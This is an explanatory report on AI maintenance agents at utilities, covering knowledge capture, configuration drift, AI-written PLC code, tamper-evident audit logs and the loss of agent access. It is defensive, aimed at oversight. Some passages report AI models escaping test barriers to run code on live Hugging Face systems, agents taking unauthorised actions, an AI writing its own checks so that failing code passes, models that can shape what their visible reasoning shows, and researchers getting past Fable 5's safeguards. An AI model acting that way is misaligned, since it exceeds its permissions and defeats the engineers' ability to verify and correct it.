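A water utility is unlikely to face a problem this difficult, because many utilities own the same model of pump and can ask each other for help. Only one site ever made Fogbank, and its makers couldn't discuss it openly. But a small utility also lacks the national laboratories and tens of millions of dollars that NNSA could draw on.

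### Copying a bomb from its description

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in 1995 that a country could lose the ability to build nuclear weapons. The physics would survive in textbooks, but the skills of designing and building a weapon exist only in people. If the people with these skills died without training successors, a later generation would have to repeat something like the original invention.

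The physicists of the wartime Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, underestimated the practical work involved. One future Nobel laureate advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had not expected.

In June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American atomic bomb. Soviet designers had excellent physicists and Stalin's highest priority, but they took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, so the four years can't be attributed to missing know-how alone.

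Britain also tried to copy the bomb, and several British scientists had worked on the original. The British effort still took longer than the Manhattan Project and produced a significantly different design. A few experienced people evidently couldn't reproduce everything that thousands had known. Similarly, a utility that interviews one retiring technician learns only that person's part of what the crew knew.

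MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that people willing to take shortcuts could build a crude device fairly quickly. A water works that loses its finer knowledge may likewise keep the water flowing, but with more broken valves and higher electricity bills.

By 1995 the weapons laboratories had put much of their knowledge into computer programs of up to a million lines. Designers at two laboratories insisted to MacKenzie and Spinardi that human judgement was still needed. They had some interest in saying so, and software later took over part of this work. In 2000, simulations were not good enough to establish that the substitute for Fogbank would behave identically. By 2007, GAO reports, they had improved enough to give NNSA more confidence in its analysis of substitutes. A good model of a plant might similarly replace some of what an expert knows.

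### Knowledge that is leaving anyway

Much plant knowledge will disappear as workers retire, even if utilities never buy an AI agent. Water Online cites an estimate that more than 30% of US water professionals will retire by 2030. Vyas and Mercangöz quote an industry forecast from the early 2020s that retirements and labour shortages could leave more than 2.1 million US manufacturing jobs unfilled by the same year. Neither figure covers electricity companies, though the IAEA has described nuclear control systems that only a few people can still maintain.

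How much knowledge a plant loses to retirement depends on how many people share each piece of it. Suppose each employee has a 30% chance of retiring by 2030, independently of the others. If a plant has 100 quirks and only one person knows each of them, it will lose 30 on average. If two people know each one, it will lose nine, and if three do, about three. Telling one colleague therefore prevents most of the loss. But retirements are not independent, because many utilities hired their most experienced people at about the same time, so two people who know the same quirk may retire together and leave nobody who knows it.

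If a utility can't fill its junior posts, its veteran has no apprentice to teach, whether or not it uses an AI agent. Having the veteran spend some time explaining the plant to an agent should then be compared with having them leave with no successor.

### Building a model of the plant from records and interviews

Companies have begun to offer software for this purpose. Water Online's *Xylem Vue Is Developing AI Agents To Improve Decision-Making And Data Governance* describes features meant to connect a utility's operating data and know-how with AI-assisted decisions. This is a vendor's description of a product in development, so it doesn't show how much know-how the product can capture.

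Vyas and colleagues give the most developed technical account, describing the knowledge graph that their agent relies on. Engineers collect the plant's diagrams, limits, and lists of interlocks and known faults, and make the terms consistent, so that "PV-12" on a drawing and "east valve" in a work order refer to the same object. They fit the facts into a schema, a general list of the kinds of things a plant contains and how they can relate. Every plant can use the same schema, so a utility with ten sites needs to develop it only once, but somebody has to fill it in for each site.

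Diagrams and interlock lists contain little tacit knowledge. An agent could add some by reading old work orders and interviewing staff. Suppose the records contain 11 work orders over 15 years that mention freeing valve 12. The agent compares their dates with weather records and finds that nine fell on days below 2°C. Several technicians did those jobs, so perhaps none of them noticed the pattern. The agent then asks a technician who is about to retire what to do when the valve sticks, and adds the answer to the graph.

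| Fact in the graph | Source | Who has confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Valve 12 isolates the east main | Piping diagram | An engineer, on site |
| It tends to stick below about 2°C | Work orders and weather records | Two technicians |
| If it sticks, back off a quarter turn and try again | Interview | Nobody yet |

An agent has advantages as an interviewer because it can read every work order beforehand, ask hundreds of specific questions and spread them over months of quiet shifts. A technician asked to "write down everything you know" will probably leave out a particular valve, but may explain it at length when asked about a specific cold night.

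Writing this knowledge down also lets people check it. Vyas and Mercangöz warn that informal rules of thumb can lead operators away from official procedures. Some of these rules should be dropped. For example, a crew may still start a pump twice because its old motor starter needed it, even though the starter was replaced years ago. Once the habit is in the graph, an engineer can ask whether it still has a purpose.

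### The cost of checking it

People still have to review at least the facts that affect safety, which takes many hours. A hypothetical plant with 2,000 pieces of equipment and ten facts about each would have 20,000 facts in its graph. If software extracted 98% of them correctly, 400 would be wrong.

| What people check | Time for each fact | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 facts, against the documents | 1 minute | 333 hours |
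| The 2,000 that affect safety, against the documents | 1 minute | 33 hours |
| The same 2,000, against the equipment itself | 30 minutes | 1,000 hours |

Checking only the safety facts against the documents takes less than a week but leaves about 360 errors elsewhere in the graph. It also can't show where the documents are wrong, which is common at a plant with decades of unrecorded modifications. Checking the equipment itself would take one engineer about six months.

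Keeping the graph up to date takes much less time than building it. If 5% of the facts change each year, checking the new ones against documents takes about 17 hours, provided somebody reports the changes. A utility that pays for the first build but skips this yearly review will have about 1,000 outdated facts after a year, and an agent will use them as readily as correct ones.

### What the model misses

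Relational knowledge is the kind an agent can capture best, but only if it asks the right question. Work orders usually record what somebody did and seldom why, so an entry that reads "valve freed" leaves out the quarter turn. If a quirk has never caused a recorded fault, the agent has no reason to ask about it. Vyas and colleagues want the graph to be complete for the faults of interest before anyone relies on it, but a utility can only check this against faults it has already thought of.

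Somatic knowledge, which people learn through their bodies and senses, needs other tools. A microphone could pick up the sound of a failing bearing, and a program could learn to recognise it, perhaps more reliably than a person. The plant could then still detect the fault, but this wouldn't preserve technicians' ability to detect it without the program. New technicians still have to turn a few stiff valves by hand to learn how they feel.

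Collective knowledge is harder still to capture. If an agent records how the crew interprets one operator's radio calls, the record will be out of date when that operator leaves. The agent also changes the crew's habits, since people who used to ask each other about a fault may now ask the agent. Interviews can't uncover facts that nobody knows, like the role of Fogbank's impurity. An agent might find some of them in the plant's data, but others will appear only when somebody replaces an old part with a better one.

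Knowledge in a graph may also reach only the agent. If the agent consults the entry on valve 12 whenever it plans a repair, the plant will run well and no recruit will need to read the entry. The utility would then lose the veteran's knowledge whenever it lost the agent. A simple precaution is to print the relevant quirks, with the reasons for them, on every work order, so that the technician at the valve sees them too.

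A utility could test its written entries while the veteran whose knowledge they record still works there. A recruit who has never done the job follows an entry while the veteran watches and speaks only to prevent damage. Each time the veteran has to step in, the entry is missing something. After reviewing its earlier warhead programme, NNSA similarly recommended demonstrating processes "early and often". The exercise also gives the recruit an hour at the equipment with the veteran, which they might otherwise lose because of the agent's efficiency.

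### Who keeps the model

Before the interviews begin, the utility should settle who will own the results. The diagrams and work orders belong to the utility, but the vendor may have supplied the schema and the software that reads it, and may use the same schema for other customers. If the contract covers only access to the service, the utility could lose the veteran's answers if the vendor leaves the market, possibly years after the veteran has gone.

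A contract can prevent this by giving the utility ownership of every fact about its plant and a full copy at regular intervals. The copy should be in a format that ordinary software can open, and should include the original interview recordings and the source of each fact, so that a later engineer can tell a measured limit from one technician's guess. It should also include the schema's definitions, because a list of links between numbered objects is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the links mean.

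Vyas and colleagues note that cloud-hosted language models expose information about the process to third parties, and a list of a plant's weak points would be valuable to an attacker. Running the model on the utility's own computers avoids that exposure, though Vyas and colleagues expect weaker reasoning for the same money. The utility could still use a weaker model for the interviews, since a technician can correct a clumsy question.

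An engineer can check the arrangement in an afternoon by opening the latest copy on a computer that doesn't have the vendor's software and trying to find out what to do when valve 12 sticks.

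## Recording and understanding what an agent has changed

Even a complete record of what is known about a plant goes out of date if an agent keeps changing the plant. Configuration drift is the growing gap between a plant's documentation and its actual settings and programs. It can build up even when every change was reasonable at the time.

### How sensible changes add up

In this invented example, an agent looks after the town's pump for a summer. The drawings show one pump that runs all the time and a second that an operator starts by hand.

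| Month | What the agent changes | Why |
|---|---|---|
| May | Raises the high-speed alarm from 90% to 95% of full speed | It sounded every hot evening |
| June | Adds PLC logic that starts the second pump once the first has run above 92% for five minutes | One pump couldn't meet evening demand |
| July | Moves "second pump running" from the alarm list to the event list | It appeared every evening |
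| August | Raises the pressure setpoint from 5.0 to 5.2 bar | Homes on a hill had weak pressure |

In the autumn, the pressure sensor drifts and starts to read low. As before, the PLC speeds up the pump, but this time no alarm sounds. At 92% the second pump starts and the first slows down, and the message about this goes to a list that nobody watches. The pressure in the main keeps rising. An engineer who trusts the drawings will waste time asking who started the second pump.

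A careful reviewer could have approved each of these changes, because the problem comes from the combination of the first three.

People cause configuration drift too, and an agent should be better at keeping records, since it can update the drawing after every job without getting tired. But it may also make far more changes. Suppose technicians make two configuration changes a week and forget to record one in five, while an agent makes 20 a day and fails to record one in 50. Over a year, the technicians would leave about 21 changes unrecorded and the agent would leave 146.

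### Programs that compile but do the wrong thing

New PLC logic is harder to check than a new setpoint. A PLC runs its program in repeated scans, each time reading its inputs, working through the logic and updating its outputs. A program can compile without errors and still produce the wrong outputs.

In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave AI models 301 mostly short PLC programming tasks and compared each program's outputs with those of a hidden reference program after every scan. Across eight models and four ways of using them, 84% of the programs compiled and 72% behaved correctly. When the models wrote a program directly from the description, the success rate was 87% on tasks whose reference program had 20 lines or fewer and 49% on those with more than 80, though there were only 27 tasks in the longest group.

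One task was a shift register, a row of four outputs that each pass their value to the next. GPT-4o's program overwrote the first output before passing on its old value, so all four outputs took the new value at once. Two scans later, a reset cleared the outputs, and they matched the reference again. A test that checked only the final scan would have passed this program. Chen and colleagues found that such a check missed 98 of 157 programs with wrong outputs.

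A correct sequence of commands may also fail because the equipment is slow. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tells a gripper to close, waits a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper takes longer to close, the lift rises without the part. To catch such errors, the researchers connected AI-written programs to a simulated plant. GPT-5.5 completed 84% of the easy cases and 25% of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. In 37% of the cases where the program passed a basic check of format and connections, it still failed the task or broke a safety rule. The researchers' reference programs completed every case safely.

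In another case, an AI system wrote a program for a gripper to hand a part to a receiver, and also wrote the properties used to check the program. Both required the receiver to confirm that it had the part before the gripper let go. The receiver could only confirm this after the release, so the program passed its checks but could never finish the job. An agent's tests of its own code are therefore weak evidence, and a plant needs at least some tests from another source.

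Neither study tested the most capable models available by late 2026, which probably do better. Neither gave the same tasks to working engineers, so the results don't show that an agent writes worse programs than a contractor would.

There is also a strong case for using AI here. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) reports that a system called Spec2Control turned written descriptions of a plant's controls into diagrams with 98.6% of the connections correct, and cut engineering effort by 94–96%. Without such savings, a utility with one overworked controls engineer might never replace a failing PLC. Kersting and Benndorf's own agent programs a small machine that sorts metal discs. Besides listing the machine's signals, they had to tell the model where the discs were stored and which way the belt ran. An engineer decides whether to install each program.

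### Whether the staff can read the code

A program may work well and still be hard for the next engineer to change. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of AI-written code, treats maintainability as separate from correctness and counts naming, structure and documentation as part of it.

There is little evidence on this for PLC code. In *AutoPLC* (2024), five specialists rated AI-written programs, and those that compiled averaged 4.19 out of 5 for ease of modification. Six of the 41 ratings were middling, mostly because of ambiguous names or unclear logic. The specialists did not rate human-written programs for comparison, and they gave their ratings without having to trace a fault in the code.

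Studies of other programming languages are less favourable. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) found significantly more "code smells" (signs of poor structure) in AI-written code than in code by professionals, and generally more on harder tasks. *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (2025) concludes from earlier research that AI can write readable and partly maintainable code but doesn't do so reliably by default.

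The programming language an agent uses may matter more to a plant than the quality of its code. According to *Exploring LLM Support for Generating IEC 61131-3 Graphic Language Programs* (2024), ladder diagrams account for more than 80% of PLC programming worldwide. They look like electrical circuits, so technicians can follow them without learning to program. Research on AI for PLC programming has concentrated on Structured Text, which looks like ordinary computer code. If an agent replaces a pump's ladder diagram with Structured Text, the pump may run better, but the plant's electricians may no longer be able to work out why it has stopped.

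A utility can require the agent to keep each program in its original language and to change as little as possible. Small edits also seem safer. *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation* (2025) tested an AI model on existing robot programs under one company's coding rules. Accuracy was fairly high overall, but the model made more errors when it had to add or reorder instructions.

### What to record about one change

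An audit trail is a protected record that lets an outsider reconstruct each change and the reasons for it. Suppose a technician has replaced the drifting pressure sensor, which measured 0 to 10 bar, with one that measures 0 to 16 bar. The agent proposes to enter the new range in the PLC.

The validator, the software that checks proposals, rejects this because of the high-pressure alarm. Years ago, somebody programmed that alarm to respond to the sensor's raw current, at 13.6 milliamps. With the old sensor, that current meant 6 bar. With the new one it would mean 9.6. The agent's second proposal changes both the range and the alarm, and an engineer approves it. A good record of the change might look like this:

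| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and time | 20418, 14 October 2026, 10:42:07 |
| Identity | upkeep-agent-1, an account that no person uses |
| Model | Supplier's model, version 3.1.4 |
| Instructions | Standing instructions, version 12; work order 7731 |
| Inputs seen | New sensor's data sheet; PLC program, version 41; current of 9.0 mA; gauge reading of 5.0 bar |
| Rejected proposal | Change the range only |
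| Reason for rejection | High-pressure alarm would not sound until 9.6 bar |
| Validator's result | Accepted second proposal, for PLC program version 42 |
| Approver | J. Ortiz, controls engineer, 10:40 |
| Old values | Range 0–10 bar; alarm at 13.6 mA |
| New values | Range 0–16 bar; alarm at 10.0 mA |
| Observed effect | Screen and gauge both at 5.0 bar (added at 10:55 as entry 20423) |
| How to undo it | Reload program version 41, but only after refitting a 0–10 bar sensor |

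The agent needs its own account. If it logs in as an engineer, nobody can later tell its changes from the engineer's. CISA and ASD's ACSC also recommend logging the inputs, outputs and timestamps of AI systems.

The record should include the model's version, because a supplier can replace the model behind a cloud service without telling the plant. Vyas and colleagues advise utilities to keep the version fixed, log it with every decision and replay a set of recorded faults before they accept an update. An agent's instructions and connections can change too. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a September 2026 blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, points out that a supplier may switch on a new feature in an approved product, or an employee may connect an approved tool to new data. Either change can affect what an agent does without going through the utility's change process.

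The log should contain copies of the agent's inputs, since a link to the manual or the sensor reading may lead to something different next year. If the agent relied on a reading of 5.0 bar when the real pressure was 5.4, a later engineer needs to see the 5.0. The log also has to contain the agent's proposal, because the same prompt may not produce it again.

Rejected proposals take up space, but they can help a later engineer avoid a hidden problem. For example, entry 20418 may be the plant's only record of an alarm programmed in milliamps.

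A validator's approval is only useful if it identifies the exact program that the validator checked. *SemaPLC* (2026) describes a PLC coding agent that tracks which program each approval covers. When Chen and colleagues ran their own reconstruction of the agent, 138 of its programs passed their tests, but for 27 of those the system had no complete, up-to-date verdict from its own checker. A plant manager could not have known from the system's approvals that those 27 programs worked.

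The instructions for undoing a change need as much care as the change itself. Reloading version 41 with the new sensor still in place will send the pressure towards 8 bar. Bilal and colleagues propose that the more authority an agent has, the more thorough its records and reversal plans should be. An agent that only reads manuals would need a short record, while one that changes a PLC would need a tested way to reverse the change before it starts.

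The log takes little storage. If an agent makes 500 proposals a day and each entry takes up 200 kilobytes, the log grows by about 37 gigabytes a year, which fits on a memory stick.

### Making alterations to the log visible

A log is append-only if people and programs can add entries but can't edit or delete them. To correct a mistake, somebody adds a new entry that refers to the incorrect one. This is why the observed effect in the example has its own number.

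Permissions enforce this rule on most people, but an administrator or an intruder may be able to get round them. Hash chaining makes such tampering visible. A hash function is a calculation that turns any piece of text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and a small change to the text gives a different one. In a chain, the code for each entry also depends on the code before it:

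h(n) = H(h(n − 1), e(n))

Here e(n) is the new entry, h(n − 1) is the previous code and H is the hash function.

In a toy version, each entry is just a pressure setpoint in tenths of a bar. Multiplying the previous code by 10, adding the setpoint and dividing by 97 leaves a remainder, which is the new code. The chain starts from a code of 0.

| Entry | Setpoint | Calculation | Code | Code if somebody later changes 52 to 55 |
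|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 + 50 = 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 52 | 500 + 52 = 552 | 67 | 70 |
| 3 | 51 | 670 + 51 = 721 | 42 | 72 |

If somebody alters entry 2 but not the codes, anyone who repeats the calculation will get 70 where the log has 67. The toy function is easy to cheat, because changing the setpoint by 97 leaves the code the same. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces a 64-character code. There is no publicly known practical way to find a different entry that gives the same code.

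An intruder who controls the whole log can still recalculate every code after the altered entry and produce a consistent chain, as in the last column of the table. To detect this, the utility must keep a copy of the latest code where the intruder can't reach it. If the shift supervisor wrote down "entry 3, code 42" on paper, a log that now ends in 72 must have been altered. The entry number also reveals whether somebody has deleted the most recent entries, which leaves a shorter but valid chain. Copying the 64 characters of a SHA-256 code by hand is tedious but possible once a day, and software can send the code to another department's server every hour.

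The chain can't show that an entry was true when written, or that every change has an entry. A utility can reduce both problems by having a gateway keep the log instead of the agent. The gateway is a separate computer that every command to the equipment would pass through. It would record the command, forward it and then record the response. If the connection fails halfway, the log contains a command without a response, so an engineer knows to check the equipment.

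### Where to keep the log

The agent should have no account on the computer that stores the log, since an agent with broad access may reach systems that its owners thought were closed to it. According to Ampyx Cyber, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in July 2026 when the models got past the barriers around the test and ran their own code on live computers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They also exchanged messages through an internal software-distribution tool, a use nobody had intended. In separate cyber tests, the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by agents in 10 of 122 runs.

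These incidents come from tests of hacking ability and can't show how often a maintenance agent would do the same, but they are a reason to protect the log with different barriers from those that contain the agent. CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer designs in which the plant's network sends data out but outside systems have no lasting way in. A utility can send out copies of its log in the same way.

At least one copy of the agent's change log should stay on site. A utility that disconnects its plant from the internet during an attack will need to know what the agent changed that morning, and it won't be able to get this from a supplier's cloud service. Staff should also be able to open the log with ordinary software and search it by equipment number.

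### Why old controllers don't record who changed them

On modern equipment, an engineer can often compare the gateway's log with the controller's own, but many old controllers don't keep one. Some accept commands through Modbus, a communication standard from 1979. A basic Modbus command to change a setting contains the controller's address, the type of command, a memory location and the new value. It has no field for a user's name, so the controller can't record who sent it. Other controllers have one shared password or just a key switch. Old controllers may also lack a reliable clock or enough memory to store a history.

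The US energy regulator FERC explains in its order *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) that exceptions to the grid's cyber security rules began as a way to avoid scrapping long-lived equipment that couldn't comply. Owners who used an exception had to take other measures that gave comparable security.

A gateway can record a user's identity before it sends an anonymous command to an old PLC, but it can't record anything about a contractor who plugs a laptop directly into the PLC. To detect changes made that way, software can copy the PLC's program and settings every night and compare them with the last approved version. A mismatch narrows the change to one day but doesn't identify the contractor, so the supervisor can check who was on site that day.

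Some controllers return only the compiled program for this comparison, without the names and comments that make it readable. An engineer can then see that the program has changed but needs the source files to understand the change. Some very old controllers stop responding if software queries them too often, so it is wise to try the comparison on a spare first.

### What an agent's explanation is worth

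A record of actions is different from an agent's explanation of them. The gateway can record that the agent raised the pump's high-speed alarm to 95%, whatever the reason. If somebody asks the agent why, the model generates more text, which may be plausible but have little to do with what caused the change. For example, the agent might cite hot weather when the main influence was a line in its instructions about reducing the number of alarms.

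Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text may give a better idea of how they reached a decision. But frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). CISA and ASD's ACSC call it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions would be adequate for operational technology.

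An engineer can test an agent's explanation of a change by experiment. If the agent says it raised the alarm limit because of hot evenings, the engineer can give the same model the same inputs with the hot evenings removed, and repeat the run several times because the output varies. If the agent still raises the limit in 18 runs out of 20, the weather can't have been the deciding factor. The experiment requires the logged inputs and the original model version, which the supplier may have withdrawn. It should also run on a copy of the system that can't send commands to the plant.

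To decide whether to keep the new alarm limit, the engineer needs to know whether it is right for the pump, and often doesn't need to know why the agent chose it. A useful entry would therefore give reasons that somebody can check without the agent, such as "the alarm sounded on 26 evenings in May, and the pressure was normal each time". The engineer can check that against the historian, the database of past readings. If it is true, it supports the change even if it played no part in the agent's decision.

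Knowing an agent's real reason for a change helps predict its next one. An agent that raised one alarm limit because of the weather will probably leave the others alone, while one that is trying to reduce the number of alarms may raise them all.

### Existing change control and CIP-010

Most well-run plants already have a change control process. Somebody requests a change, an engineer considers its effects, and a manager authorises it. Staff then test it, install it, check the result and update the drawings.

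This process works when a person has time to think about each change, which is difficult at 20 changes a day. Keeping the full process for consequential changes would help, but the utility should also look at all the changes together. A monthly page listing every change to one pump would have put the summer's first two changes side by side. An engineer might then have noticed that the second pump starts at 92%, before the alarm at 95% can sound.

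Part of this process is compulsory for the North American power grid. NERC, the organisation that writes the grid's reliability standards, requires owners to authorise and document changes from a baseline configuration under a standard called CIP-010. In the version in force in 2026, the baseline lists each system's firmware, software, open network ports and security patches, but not its setpoints or alarm limits.

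In March 2026 FERC approved a new version of NERC's standard, *CIP-010-5*. It is expected to become mandatory in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026), and owners may adopt it earlier. The new version drops the fixed baseline and applies to changes that alter how a cyber security control behaves, such as new firmware or a different way of logging in. On the most important systems, owners must test these changes before installing them. They must also check for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days, if the equipment allows it.

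FERC worried about the phrase "per system capability", which lets owners exempt a "black box" device that can't do what the standard requires. It approved the wording but told NERC to set clear criteria for the exemption and make owners report when they use it. Old equipment may therefore remain exempt, but regulators should at least learn how much exempt equipment there is.

The standard leaves several gaps for a plant that uses agents:

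- It doesn't apply to water works, or to grid owners with only low-impact systems.
- It concerns cyber security, so an agent could change when a protective relay trips without altering any control that CIP-010-5 covers. Other standards deal with some protection settings.
- NERC accepts a record that authorises a system to automate changes. One signature could therefore cover thousands of changes, and an owner could comply without being able to explain any particular one.
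- Owners normally have to keep their evidence for three years. The danger of refitting an old 0-to-10 bar sensor lasts as long as there is one on the shelf, so a utility should keep such entries for the life of the equipment.

Changes to the AI itself are a further problem. Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy, argues that a model update can change the advice an operator sees without altering the baseline. Its later post, *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*, reports that FERC staff who audited utilities in 2026 found AI tools with capabilities that existing reviews had not assessed. Ampyx Cyber has an interest in the problem because it advises utilities on such matters, but FERC conducted the audits itself.

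### Can an engineer rebuild last month's plant?

A utility can comply with every rule without its staff understanding its configuration. A more direct test of their understanding is whether an engineer can, without the agent's help, rebuild last month's configuration and explain why today's is different.

Suppose a plant saves a copy of all its programs and settings on the first of each month. For a test on 1 November, the engineer loads the 1 September copy onto a spare PLC or a simulator and applies every change in the log up to 1 October. The result should match the 1 October copy exactly. Any mismatch means that a change is missing from the log or that an entry is wrong.

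The engineer then compares the system's state on 1 October with its state today. An agent that makes 20 changes a day makes about 600 a month. Some will cancel out, but several hundred differences may remain, so the engineer picks 30 at random to explain. Each explanation requires finding the entry, naming the person or rule that authorised the change, and confirming the reason from the plant's own data. At five minutes each, this takes two and a half hours. If the engineer can explain all 30, the utility can be 95% confident that fewer than one difference in ten lacks an explanation. Changes to alarms, protective limits and PLC logic are few enough to check in full.

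The kind of failure helps to locate the problem:

| What the engineer finds | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| A setting has changed but the log has no entry | Somebody bypassed the gateway |
| The entry exists but nobody can confirm the reason | The log contains only the agent's own account |
| The old program won't open or load | The plant has lost a source file or a vendor's programming tool |
| Settings match but the pump behaves differently | Some settings are stored elsewhere, such as in the motor drive |
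| The engineer can follow each change but not the whole program | The logic needs simplifying or better comments |

The engineer should be someone who did not approve the changes, since an approver may fill gaps in the record from memory. The engineer can use ordinary search software, but asking the agent to summarise the log would defeat the purpose. The test is a proposal rather than an established practice, so the times are guesses. The first attempt at an old plant will probably take days because of discrepancies that predate the agent.

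A utility should therefore run the test once before the agent makes its first change, so that it has a baseline and doesn't blame the agent for 20 years of missing paperwork. If the engineer can't explain several of the 30 differences in a later test, the utility can suspend the agent's authority to make that kind of change until someone has traced them.

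## How a utility can lose its agent

A utility that suspends its own agent can choose a quiet time to do it. Most other losses of an agent begin outside the plant, and their effect depends mainly on how much warning the staff get and how long the agent is unavailable.

| Type of loss | Warning | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud or network outage | None | Usually hours |
| Gradual loss of accuracy | Hidden | Weeks, until somebody notices |
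| Maker retires the model | Months | Permanent |
| Security shutdown | Minutes or none | Until staff trust the agent again |
| Vendor failure or contract dispute | Anything from none to months | Weeks, or permanent |
| Government order | Hours | 18 days in the one known case |

At the illustrative plant, an agent handles 38 of the 40 interventions needed each year. If the agent is unavailable for 14 hours, there is about a one-in-16 chance that staff will have to handle at least one of those interventions themselves. If it is unavailable for 18 days, they should expect to handle about two. These estimates assume that faults and agent outages are unrelated, which can be badly wrong because a storm or cyber attack can cause both.

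### Outages that last for hours

Most agents rely on a model in another company's data centre, so they stop working when the model, the cloud or the connection fails. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a cloud outage in Northern Virginia that lasted about 14 and a half hours, from 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025 to 2:20 pm the next day. A database service returned errors for the first three hours. From 5:30 am until the afternoon, some of the equipment that spreads requests across servers had connection errors. A customer's software could therefore have recovered overnight and failed again in the morning, so it would be unwise to hand work back to an agent as soon as it starts responding.

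Failures of the model itself can be shorter. *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (2026), from the independent tracking site IsAIDownNow, records 78 minutes of trouble at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic reported finding the cause within eight minutes and installing a fix ten minutes later, but the site did not report the service as normal for another hour. The errors affected Anthropic's large and small models at once, so a utility that had planned to switch from one Claude model to another would have gained little.

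That pattern may be common. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services, and models that share servers tend to fail together. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 serious incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. It recommends more automatic switching to working equipment.

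During the November incident, some requests failed while others went through. A partial outage like this can be worse for a plant than a complete one. For example, the agent might change the new pressure sensor's range in the PLC, then lose access to its model before it changes the matching alarm. The pump would keep running, but the high-pressure alarm wouldn't sound until 9.6 bar. The gateway that passes on the agent's commands could prevent this by holding each job's commands until all of them have arrived.

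### The withdrawal of June 2026

In June 2026, a government order removed two models that were working normally. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It had also given a few partners Mythos 5 for defensive cyber security. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. It used the department's export powers to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. An American utility with only American staff would have lost access too, even though the order was not aimed at it.

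Willison (2026), a software developer, timed the cut-off with a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model last replied just before 9:58 pm. A minute later, four hours and 38 minutes after the order, the script received an error message recommending Opus 4.8, an older Claude model. Willison had read Anthropic's announcement by 9:01 pm, so customers who were following the news had about an hour to prepare, but the night shift at a water works probably would not have been following it.

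Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) makes clear that customers who bought the model through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft also lost access to it.

The government acted after Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested older and weaker models and reported that they could find the same vulnerabilities. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), five US senators accepted that the administration may have had real security concerns, but objected to an unpredictable process that gave customers, including operators of critical infrastructure, no way to plan.

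The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. DW quotes Anthropic describing them as organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the government named them in an annex to its letter and kept the controls for everyone else. A large power company might therefore have had a model back after two weeks, while a small or foreign utility waited until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Both models returned on 1 July.

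Fable 5 came back with a stricter classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and said that Opus 4.8 would handle the blocked requests. An agent that edits PLC programs does a lot of this work. After such a return, a utility would need to repeat its acceptance tests, because an older model might now be making some of the edits.

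### What the withdrawal cost customers

The complaints came mostly from cybersecurity and technology companies. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than 100 executives asked the administration to lift the ban, saying it had taken the best models away from people defending computer systems. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned that a blunt restriction could slow the repair of security flaws.

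The immediate damage was limited because Fable 5 had been available for only three days, according to *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, by the technology advisory firm Gartner. Few customers had built anything important on it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. ENEOS kept its much simpler controller in advisory mode for six months, so a careful utility would not have been using Fable 5 at all. The case is good evidence of how fast an order can take effect, but not of how much harm one would do to a plant that had relied on the same model for two years.

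No one can estimate from a single case how often this will happen, either. An executive order that June had called for a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models before release. The administration had still not published it by October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered or even who was allowed to see it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. A published process could make sudden withdrawals rarer if it catches problems before customers start to depend on a model.

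An agent that was withdrawn for eighteen days and otherwise never failed would have been available for about 95% of the year.

### Losses that come slowly

An agent can also get worse while appearing to work normally. Its maker may alter the model or its safeguards, or the plant may change while the agent's knowledge graph stays the same. In either case, the agent makes a few more wrong diagnoses without producing an error message.

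Vyas and colleagues recommend replaying recorded faults before each update, which would also work as a weekly check. Suppose a utility keeps 40 past faults whose causes it has confirmed, and the agent normally gets 95% of them right, or 38. The supervisor investigates whenever the agent gets six or more wrong. If nothing has changed, that will happen by chance about once in 72 weeks. If the agent's true accuracy has fallen to 80%, the first weekly test will trigger an investigation about five times in six.

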